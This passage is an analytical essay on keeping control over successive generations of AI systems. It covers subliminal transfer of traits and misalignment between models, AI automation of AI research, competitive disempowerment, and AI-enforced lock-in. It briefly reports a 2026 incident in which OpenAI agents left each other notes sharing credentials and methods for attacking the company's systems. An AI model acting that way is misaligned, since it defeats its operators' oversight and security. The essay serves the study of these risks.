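Overseeing a more capable system across a gap of 2,000 points is hopeless in one step but fairly manageable in ten. Twenty steps do slightly worse than ten, because every step is another chance to fail. If overseers had no built-in advantage, dividing the gap would reduce the chance of success, since even an opponent of equal ability would win half the time at each step. The case for a chain therefore depends on finding forms of oversight that give the overseer a large advantage.

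### Traits that pass unnoticed

A successor can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

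Bad behaviour spread in the same way. One teacher had learned to misbehave by training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists it wrote. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started as the same model or as closely related ones. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two networks start out identical, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher overall, and will usually bring it closer. This could help each generation pass on good values, but a generation whose values have gone wrong could pass those on too, and inspecting the training data may not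 reveal the problem. Using unrelated models as teachers would prevent this, but developers often prefer to build each model on the last. Ems copied from one brain would have a similar problem when checking one another, because they would share that person's blind spots.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 raised the same worry outside the laboratory. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, describes how the company's agents found they could write files in an internal software store. They left one another notes there, sharing credentials and methods for attacking OpenAI's own systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI kept training the same model afterwards instead of returning to an earlier version. Clark isn't certain of this, and urged the company to explain what it did. If Mowshowitz is right, later models may have inherited whatever made the agents behave that way.

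### AI systems that help build their successors

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building the next generation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

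People still supply most of the ideas behind new models. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited humans with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with the company's coding assistant. Infobae reports that one researcher told the company they had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

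PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems can improve other AI models. The best score rose from 9.9 per cent in September 2025 to 23.2 per cent in March 2026 and 44.7 per cent later in 2026. The human baseline is 51.1 per cent, and Clark expects AI systems to pass it before the end of the year.

Control depends more on who checks the work than on who does it. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they also have to watch the AI agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and hopes it will also work on alignment.

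Alignment may still fall behind capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to help with alignment, but probably not fast enough to keep up with a surge in pretraining that could come as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Chen and colleagues suggest one reason is that researchers usually get quick feedback on whether a model has become more capable, while some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They also cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks that people judge badly, because people miss the researchers' errors. If capability improves faster than the checks, the gap at each link will be wider than its designers planned for, unless developers wait between generations for the checks to catch up.

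### Whether the last link cares about the first

Some critics think the last generation in a long chain would not care about the first, even if every handover seemed to go well. They compare this to evolution, in which fish became humans over hundreds of millions of years, though no generation differed much from its parents. Humans care about music, justice and money, and very little about anything that mattered to those fish. Artificial minds could drift further because they would have no shared biology.

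One objection to the analogy with evolution is that no fish ever tried to control its descendants or checked how they were turning out. Evolution also preserved a good deal. Humans still feel hunger and fear, and some of our genes have hardly changed since our ancestors lived in the sea, because animals in which those genes failed left few offspring. Traits can therefore be passed on faithfully over an enormous number of generations if something keeps removing the failures. But evolution removed failures to survive and reproduce, and a chain of successors would keep caring about humans only if something removed the successors that had stopped caring.

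Computers can also copy information almost perfectly, which fish could not do, so an AI system could pass its goals to an identical copy without any drift. This helps little when the successor is more capable and has a different design, because someone has to express the old goals in the new mind and can make errors in doing so. A generation could rely on exact copies if it were willing to give up most further improvement.

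A short chain of handovers might be enough for people with modest aims. If each handover has a 99 per cent chance of success, about 90 per cent of chains survive ten handovers. By then the successors might be able to solve problems that humans can't, including how to make later handovers safer. Even a chain that eventually failed would have given people more time. This is a good reason to try if people mainly want safety for themselves and their children, provided the handovers don't come so quickly that the whole chain ends within a few decades. It is a much weaker reason for anyone who wants strong control over all later generations.

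The chain could also fail in a way that no check on individual links would detect. Every successor might be faithful to the one before it, but if those that devoted the fewest resources to their ancestors grew fastest, the society they formed might still stop serving humans.

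## Competition among successors

Makers could lose control of their successors even if every handover goes well and each successor starts out obedient, spending part of its resources on what its makers want. Successors will probably differ in how much they spend this way. Those that spend less can invest more, so they grow faster and may in time hold most of the world's resources. This can happen without any successor rebelling or changing its mind, as long as there are many independent successors, the differences between them last, and their copies or descendants behave much like the originals.

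Selection among competing successors always favours whatever grows fastest, unlike cultural drift, which can go in any direction. This selection needs many competitors, whereas in a foom one system outgrows everyone else. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge called the future with many competing AIs "AI polytheism" and the future with one dominant AI "AI monotheism".

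### How a small difference adds up

Suppose every successor earns 10 per cent on its resources in each period. One group reinvests everything and grows at 10 per cent. The other spends a tenth of its income on its makers' wishes and grows at 9 per cent. If the faster group starts with 1 per cent of the total, the slower group is 99 times as large, and the two become equal after *n* periods, where

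(1.10/1.09)ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 503.

After another 503 periods, the faster group holds 99 per cent. Even a group that began with a millionth of the total would reach half after about 1,500 periods.

If a period is a year, the makers have five centuries to respond. Successors that think and copy themselves quickly might achieve the same growth in much less time.

| Length of a period | Faster group reaches half | Both groups together need all the Sun's energy |
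|---|---|---|
| Year | 503 years | about 350 years |
| Month | 42 years | 29 years |
| Week | just under 10 years | just under 7 years |
| Day | 17 months | about a year |

The last column assumes that energy use, now about 20 trillion watts, grows as fast as the economy. The faster group would then hold only about a fifth of the total by the time energy use reached the Sun's entire output. To reach half, it would have to expand to other stars, get more out of each unit of energy, or take resources from the slower group. A one-point difference in growth therefore works too slowly to matter much before other limits do. A larger difference would work faster. For example, if the slower group spent half its income and grew at 5 per cent, the faster one would catch up in 99 periods, by which time the slower group would have grown only 124-fold.

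The example also assumes that the makers' wishes always cost the same share of income. Suppose the slower group instead spent a fixed amount, equal to a tenth of its first-period income, and reinvested the rest. The faster group would then never hold more than about 1.1 per cent. A generation that wants only a comfortable retirement may therefore eventually cost its successors a negligible share of their income. A generation that wants to approve important decisions, or to choose what the whole economy is for, imposes a cost that grows with the economy, so competition selects much more strongly against this kind of control than against comfort.

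### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described where such competition could lead. In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their mental work to standard modules that do it better, until nothing conscious is left. In another, agents that spend time on art, humour and play lose out to agents that only work. Bostrom suggests that evolution might not preserve art and humour even though it produced them, because they may have spread partly by showing a person's abilities to mates and allies, and future minds could find more efficient ways to prove what they can do. He thought that avoiding such outcomes might require a singleton, a single decision-making body able to prevent any challenge to its rule.

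Assadi calls this general kind of future evolutionary. In it, competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with farming, though the result need not be bad. Such a future could last if technology stops improving, because whatever wins at that level of technology would keep winning. Competition could also change what the competitors want. If they later found a way to stop competing and choose the future together, it would be too late for their original makers, because the competitors would choose according to their changed values.

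Competition may seem weak today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. This leaves them with more pollution and less energy, but they keep their international standing. Assadi gives two reasons not to expect competition to stay this weak. Most people in rich countries live far above subsistence, which could not continue forever if populations kept growing and resources did not. Technology is also changing too quickly for selection to spread the practices best suited to each stage.

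He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition always wins without them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put each of these probabilities at 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future, if humanity survived long enough to have one. To get the figure below 1 per cent, someone equally confident of each condition would have to be about 79 per cent sure of each. The formula depends on the assumption that nothing else could help, and Assadi says only that it is difficult to see what else would.

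Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Rival powers could perhaps do something similar by jointly building robots to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. A programming contest in 2015 asked people to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

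### Losing influence while every AI obeys

Humans could also lose control through competition among their own firms and governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and none of them can work without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

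About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so most economic activity consists of people making things for other people. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, firms that kept humans in charge would fall behind. Most people would then lose their wages, along with their power to strike or boycott.

AI could also weaken the state's need for its population, which gives voters much of their power. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lived on taxes from AI companies, with automated police and troops, to become similarly unresponsive to its citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its example gives some hope to countries with strong institutions, though Norway still needs its citizens to run its government.

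The cultural route is less familiar. Until recently, only people could carry and spread ideas, so the most destructive ideas tended to disappear with the communities that held them. AI systems can now spread ideas too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. News stories and conversations about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that lasts because machines reproduce it easily.

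These systems may not correct one another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend some of their AI profits on lobbying and advertising against restrictions.

People might stay rich even as they lose control. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Strong control is already lost under relative disempowerment.

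The argument relies on plausible mechanisms and historical parallels, which don't show how quickly any of this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. That is a large assumption, because millions of people who had just lost their jobs would still have votes and a strong reason to stop the progress. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said he expects politicians to promise to protect human jobs and then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it. He also thinks governments would restrict protest once a third or more of their citizens had time for it. It is unclear why every government would manage to suppress its protesters before any government gave in, though one that gave in alone might fall behind the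 others.

### Whether it could happen within decades

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an online essay from 2025, assumes that nearly everything optimists expect comes true. AI improves smoothly, superintelligent systems are moderately kind, and defences stop any attempt at runaway self-improvement. The Earth starts out as a protected zone, and something like property rights survives. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge. The essay still guesses that most biological humans would be dead 10 to 80 years later, or would have become digital minds, perhaps without quite consenting. It calls 80 years very unrealistic.

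The argument is that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least one lineage will want to expand as fast as it can. There is plenty for everyone at first, but once every resource in the solar system has an owner, protecting a small population of slow humans on valuable land continually takes resources. The author describes playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an alien planet, and trying not to harm the native creatures. The only known oil lay under one of their colonies, and the temptation to clear them away grew during the long search for another field. Real empires faced similar temptations and often gave in, which is fair evidence that ordinary decency doesn't reliably protect weak groups with valuable land.

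The dates are guesses that aren't based on a model. In the earlier example, the faster group would reach half within 10 to 80 years if a period lasted between one week and two months. The economy would then be doubling every two to fifteen months, and the two groups would need more energy than the Sun supplies. A bigger difference in growth, or open seizure, would make the dates easier to believe.

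The essay accepts that superintelligent systems could foresee this and agree to prevent it. But they would have to agree while the systems that still cared about something besides growth were strong enough to enforce the agreement. During a one-year delay, fast minds might live through hundreds or thousands of subjective years and many generations. A reader replied that nobody has described a plausible good future that includes an authority powerful enough to enforce such an agreement, and preferred to muddle through. The reader compared today's planners to someone in 1712 who sees an early steam engine and tries to make sure industrialisation goes well.

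### Growing first and spending later

Loyal successors could avoid losing ground by copying the faster-growing ones. The slower group in the example grows at 9 per cent only because it spends some of its returns instead of reinvesting them all. If it reinvested everything, it would keep its 99 per cent share and could give its makers what they wanted later.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano stated the general idea that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence. The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any move and then use the same method. In Christiano's version, the influence has to be flexible, meaning that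 its holders can use it for any purpose later.

If the assumption holds, selection removes impatient successors but doesn't favor one long-term goal over another. A successor that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wanted to serve its makers would have the same reasons to save, so neither would outgrow the other. This is the best reply to the selection argument. It also applies to the fixed-cost example, because the makers could live on a modest allowance while they waited.

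A group that saves its resources for later must decide when to start spending them. If competition never stops, the group begins to lose ground as soon as it spends, so it can never safely start. Waiting therefore works only if the competitors eventually reach a stage where each can hold what it has, and if the savers still want the same thing when that stage arrives. A lineage that has spent a thousand generations gathering resources might come to value gathering for its own sake, and its makers' wishes would then have no effect.

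In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, argued that human owners might hold their AI systems back, because people misjudge what they want and can't copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. An AI system that respected its owner's mistakes would therefore do worse than an unaligned one that pursued its own goals well. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, such as to make money for the owner and keep the owner in control of it, and that the AI system could work out the rest. This answers much of the objection, but owners who give broad instructions no longer choose what their AI systems do from day to day, and they would need to trust systems they couldn't check.

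Christiano worried instead that some people don't care about the distant future, and that others may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time. Even if the assumption held for everyone who tried to follow it, their share of resources could still shrink.

### When copying the winner defeats the purpose

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and what those values protect. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the parent supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parent cares about. Carlsmith is sure that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive for almost every task, but human values might still compete if capable AI systems worked to promote them.

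He then divides competition into two kinds. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides would prefer to have smaller arsenals and save money, so they have a reason to negotiate. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help with problems like this. The second kind arises when some goals take fewer resources to pursue than others, and negotiation can't remove that advantage.

His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume as fast as possible and has no further use for what it takes. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would let a traveller reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted galaxies for anything else, even for making paperclips, would not do it, but a locust would. Nobody can persuade a locust to slow down by offering it a share of the resources saved, because it has no use for them. Less extreme agents could have similar advantages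 if they were willing to lie, or if they did not care what their own successors valued and so put no resources into preventing drift. Agents that want to protect biological humans have a weakness that rivals can attack, because humans are fragile.

These examples show that strategy stealing can fail, but they don't establish how often it would. A growth rate is also too simple a measure of strength. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses on land, so there may be no single type that wins everywhere. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be as empty as people imagine, because locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence to compete, and consciousness might come with intelligence, though nobody knows. He still thinks the best futures require preventing or limiting some forms of competition, and the power this would take frightens him. He compares it to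 the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

### Owners with loyal AI representatives

A capable and loyal AI system could warn its owner that rivals were growing faster, explain why, and offer to spend less or to support a new law. An owner who then lost ground would have done so by choice. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar idea among their remedies, proposing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with the competition.

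Whether the owners would have time to act depends on the length of a period. In the original example, the faster group takes 77 periods to grow from 1 to 2 per cent of the total. That is a lifetime if a period is a year, but only about eighteen months if it is a week. A legislature may need longer to pass a law. Owners could let their representatives act without consulting them, but they would then have little part in the decisions.

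A warning also doesn't solve a collective problem. Every owner might want all firms to keep humans in charge, while each owner's adviser correctly reported that any firm doing so alone would go bankrupt. The representatives would have to bargain with one another, and they might be better at it than people are. Even if they reached an agreement, selection would continue among the owners. Those who consumed least and cared least about other people would accumulate the most, so a generation might keep control as a group while a few misers ended up with nearly all of that control.

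Wiblin put a simpler version of the reply to Duvenaud: if humans own all the AI systems, they will receive the profits and become richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The landowners did better than he suggests. Many profited from coal under their estates and from rents in growing towns, and their decline came mainly after about 1880, when cheap imported grain cut farm rents. They stayed rich for a century, but industrialists and voters gradually took control of the country. Duvenaud admits that he can't decisively rule out humans collecting a small rent forever. But he fears that others would come to see using an acre of land to support a few people as a criminal waste if it could support millions of digital minds.

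### Shelter for slower growers

A slower group doesn't need to keep up if nobody can take what it has. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders, some of whom still live as foragers on islands in the Indian Ocean. For thousands of years, farmers couldn't reach the most remote islands. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing in one can affect another. Successors could compete hard until they reached such a refuge and then turn to what they really valued.

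Some people also expect defence to beat attack in space much sooner, because the distances are great. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident they are. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of it, and thought everything would be lost if it were false, would expect to lose 20 per cent of the future's value by leaving locusts alone. That loss may be better than the risk of giving anyone the power to stop them. But the estimate covers only attacks on territory somebody already holds. Locusts might reach most of the unclaimed galaxies first, and a good defence would then protect their claims too.

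A refuge also protects its inhabitants only from outsiders. If the inhabitants could copy themselves and keep what they earned, those who spent the least on their makers would still outgrow the others.

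## Making one generation's choices permanent

The most ambitious proposal for strong control is an authority with no rivals and goals that never change. With no rivals, it could stop the competition that weakens a generation's influence. Because its goals would also stay fixed, the generation that set it up could bind every later one.

### Singletons and lock-in

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a single decision-making body that prevents challenges to its own rule and controls major features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a moral code whose followers must favour one another, if it spread so widely that everyone else gained by joining. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies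 were within reach.

A singleton doesn't have to make anything permanent. A world republic could reverse its laws at every election, and a world dictator could retire. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) try to define what permanence requires in *AGI and Lock-in*. They say an event locks in a feature of the world if the feature's long-run outcome was uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They prefer this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which the feature becomes almost impossible to change, because that raises the question of who might change it. A ruler who could repeal a law tomorrow, but will never want to, has locked it in for practical purposes. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from one that a society has thought about for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

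Lock-in can also happen without a singleton. If independent groups settled space in different directions and could all defend what they held, it might never be possible to reunite them.

### Why regimes have ended

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. No government has come close to lasting that long, so they begin by examining why governments fall or change course.

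| Cause | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers age and die | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that are lost |
| Supporters rebel or stand aside | The Mamluks killed Turanshah | Loyal machines do the work of soldiers and officials |
| The population rises up | Crowds and mutinous troops brought down the Tsar in 1917 | The regime becomes far stronger than its population |
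| Outsiders intervene | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years | A worldwide regime has no outsiders |
| Technology favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Invention runs out, or the regime is too dominant for any invention to matter |

Removing one cause would not achieve much. Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term futures, has estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most lose power for reasons other than aging. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, because those two regimes were unusually good at surviving other threats. Agelessness would help a ruler most after the other four causes had been dealt with.

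### Storing a goal in a mind

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill turns the argument into a recipe for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts this AGI in charge, or builds soldiers and police robots that obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
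3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working systems still have the same goals after all they have learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Later readers have to decide how a text applies to cases its writers never imagined, but a stored mind could consider those cases itself. It might be an em of a founder, or an AI system that had spent years discussing borderline cases with the founders.

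A drawback of ems is that copies of one person could end up in conflict because, as Finnveden and his co-authors point out, people want things for themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with his copies. Stalin would be an especially poor person to copy because he had many of his own colleagues shot.

Storing the mind accurately is the easiest part. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in any year, that flips are independent, and that a program compares all *n* copies once a year and restores the majority value. The stored bit goes wrong only if more than half the copies flip in the same year, which has probability

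Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a human brain would take up about 100 terabytes, or 800 trillion bits.

| Copies | Chance per year that a given bit goes wrong | Wrong bits in the whole mind |
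|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 8 trillion a year |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion a year |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | about 350,000 a year |
| 21 | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁶ | one every 39 years |
| 41 | 1 in 4.5 × 10³⁰ | one every 6 quadrillion years |

Real hardware is much more reliable than this, and engineers have error-correcting codes that need far less extra storage. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent. A fire that destroys a building destroys every copy in it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world.

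### Keeping the mind from changing

Error correction can't stop a mind from changing its values as it learns. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning new facts. If its values are spread throughout its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, what it learns might change them even if every bit is stored and processed correctly.

Finnveden and his co-authors therefore want the institution to keep power away from systems that have been running for a long time. The institution would often reset systems that do routine work to an earlier, tested state, and other systems would watch them. For a hard decision, it would start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and have them debate. If copies that heard the same arguments in a different order reached different verdicts, that would be a sign of drift. If the institution couldn't resolve the disagreement,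 it could choose a tolerable compromise and keep its systems away from the troublesome argument in future. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophy and eventually halt all technical and social change.

These precautions are plausible, but a fresh copy would be badly out of date. A judge from 2050 who had to rule on a dispute in the year 12,050 would need a long briefing, and whoever prepared it could influence the verdict. The copies could commission several briefings and compare them. Finnveden and his co-authors think this would remove much, though perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness.

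The tests also work best when the system under test is no more capable than the testers, so the safest policy is never to improve the AI. An institution that did want better systems could have many weaker ones check each slightly stronger one, but errors would build up as they do in the chain of handovers. The permanent institution would therefore control later generations largely by preventing them from becoming more capable than its own guards.

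The guards would also have to watch everyone else. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one artificial guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of the world economy. The price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would drop to 7 per cent of that output in 8 to 26 years. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

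### What could still break it

Natural disasters are a smaller threat to machines than to people. Ord puts the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines with nuclear power or stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared. In one or two billion years the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, and an institution that had halted all technical progress might be unable to leave.

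An attack on computer security would be harder to survive, because every copy would share any flaw in the original mind, and error correction would preserve it. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the institution when they met, though that is probably billions of years away.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that the institution would last long enough for any of this to matter. He notes that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, and it "consistently rots". The comparison with firms and nations is weak, since they consist of people who come and go. Software is a better comparison, because old programs mostly fail when everything around them has changed and their code has not. A mind reset to its original state every week might cope equally badly with a changing world. The institution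 could avoid this by keeping the world from changing, but everyone in it would have to give up a great deal.

Finnveden and his co-authors are confident in their arguments about storage and fending off rivals, but less sure that goals would stay fixed. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered. Holden Karnofsky, who used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, is more doubtful. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in the weak point of his own argument.

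### What the founders would need first

The plan works only if someone has solved alignment. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough. The guards need only be about as capable as humans. They can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban anything better, and their values need only be close to the founders' own. But nobody has solved even this version, and the founders would have to solve it before less carefully built systems took over.

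The plan also assumes a dominant coalition. MacAskill thinks one could easily emerge if AI starts speeding up AI research, because a small lead might quickly become decisive. Hanson thinks only something like a foom would produce such dominance, and he considers a foom unlikely.

The coalition would not need perfect security at the start. MacAskill suggests that rulers who were safe for ten years could use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such stages add up to more than a million years. If each stage had a 95 per cent chance of success, 42 per cent of regimes would complete all seventeen. If the chance of failure started at 5 per cent and halved at every stage, about 90 per cent would. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, rulers would have to halve their yearly risk at each stage to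 hold the risk per stage at 5 per cent. For 90 per cent of regimes to survive, the yearly risk would have to fall at each stage to a quarter of its previous level. There is no historical record of rulers improving their security at that pace, though none of them had AGI.

Finally, the founders need goals that they can write down or embody in a mind. A dictator might manage this. People today do not share a single set of goals, so most of the eight billion people alive would live under goals that others had chosen.

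If the founders managed all of this, they would face one handover instead of a hundred. If each handover had a 99 per cent chance of success, that would raise the chance of keeping control from 37 to 99 per cent. But the founders would still have to solve the original problem for the first controlled generation. They would have to direct agents strong enough to overpower them, and they might get only one attempt. If the first guards wanted something slightly different from what their makers intended, the copying and checking would protect the mistake. Even if the guards wanted exactly what was intended, the founders might come to regret their choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI-enforced treaties could persist even after every party wanted to end them.

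### Value totalitarianism

Hanson calls this approach "value totalitarianism", after a comparison with political totalitarianism in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*. Political totalitarians control social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change, and they will give up economic growth to do it. Value totalitarians would control everything that affects values, and would hold back more capable descendants until they could be sure what those descendants would want.

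Hanson's objection is practical as well as moral. In his view, the plan works only if AI systems whose goals designers can read and set arrive early and are about as efficient as other kinds. Stopping every other team would also require power over everyone in the world who creates descendants. Applying the same policy to children and genetically enhanced people would require an authority to check which genes parents chose and what they taught at home. Hanson is wary of anyone holding that much power, but his own argument helps explain why he still kept the approach on his list. If faster change makes conflict between generations worse, people who want to avoid that conflict have few easy options.

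Hanson was criticising a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon. One reply on their behalf is that someone could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, and nobody would conclude that we should treat it like a child. This doesn't help with ems or children, but it is a good answer for AI systems that have no interests of their own, because banning certain designs would then be more like arms control than brainwashing.

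MacAskill expects that a future dictator would be less likely to terrorise unwilling subjects than to design subjects who supported the regime. Such a ruler would not need to watch anyone. People in a badly run country can emigrate, copy more successful neighbours or hope that one of them intervenes. According to Bostrom, people would lose these options if a singleton went bad, because it has no neighbours. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it for this reason.

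### Fixing procedures and leaving outcomes open

Some people who take lock-in seriously would rather settle how later generations make decisions than what they decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed fifth of a very rich world should be worth more to either government than a one-in-five chance of all of it. Both would need to sign before either has won, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterward.

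They also suggest an agreement to put off settling other star systems. They estimate that less than a minute of the Sun's energy output could launch a one-kilogram probe towards each of ten billion galaxies, and whoever arrived first might be able to keep what they found.

The longest proposed delay before any irreversible step is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would first make itself safe and then work out what is worth doing. Ord has suggested it might last centuries or more, and MacAskill once said perhaps a million years.

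These proposals amount to strong control only if they still hold when a later generation objects. The agreement between the United States and China binds people who are alive now, and it would control later generations only if machines kept enforcing it after the signatories died. A permanent ban on dictatorship would be strong control over one matter, because a later majority that wanted a dictator could not have one. Germany's 1949 constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, although Germans could still replace the whole document. A long reflection of a million years would be strong control over timing, because some 40,000 human generations would have to wait whether or not they wanted to.

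A founding generation could also settle a great deal through procedure, by fixing who can vote, even if it left everything else open. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving each running copy of an AI system one vote would hand power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. Letting only biological humans vote would keep humans in charge of artificial successors for as long as anyone enforced the rule.

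MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox": people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. Hanson replies that any central power able to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could impose its own values permanently, and that MacAskill never considers this danger. Hanson had titled a 2021 post on the idea *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. His objection is serious because the guards of an open-ended debate would differ from the guards of a fixed constitution only in their instructions, not in their powers.

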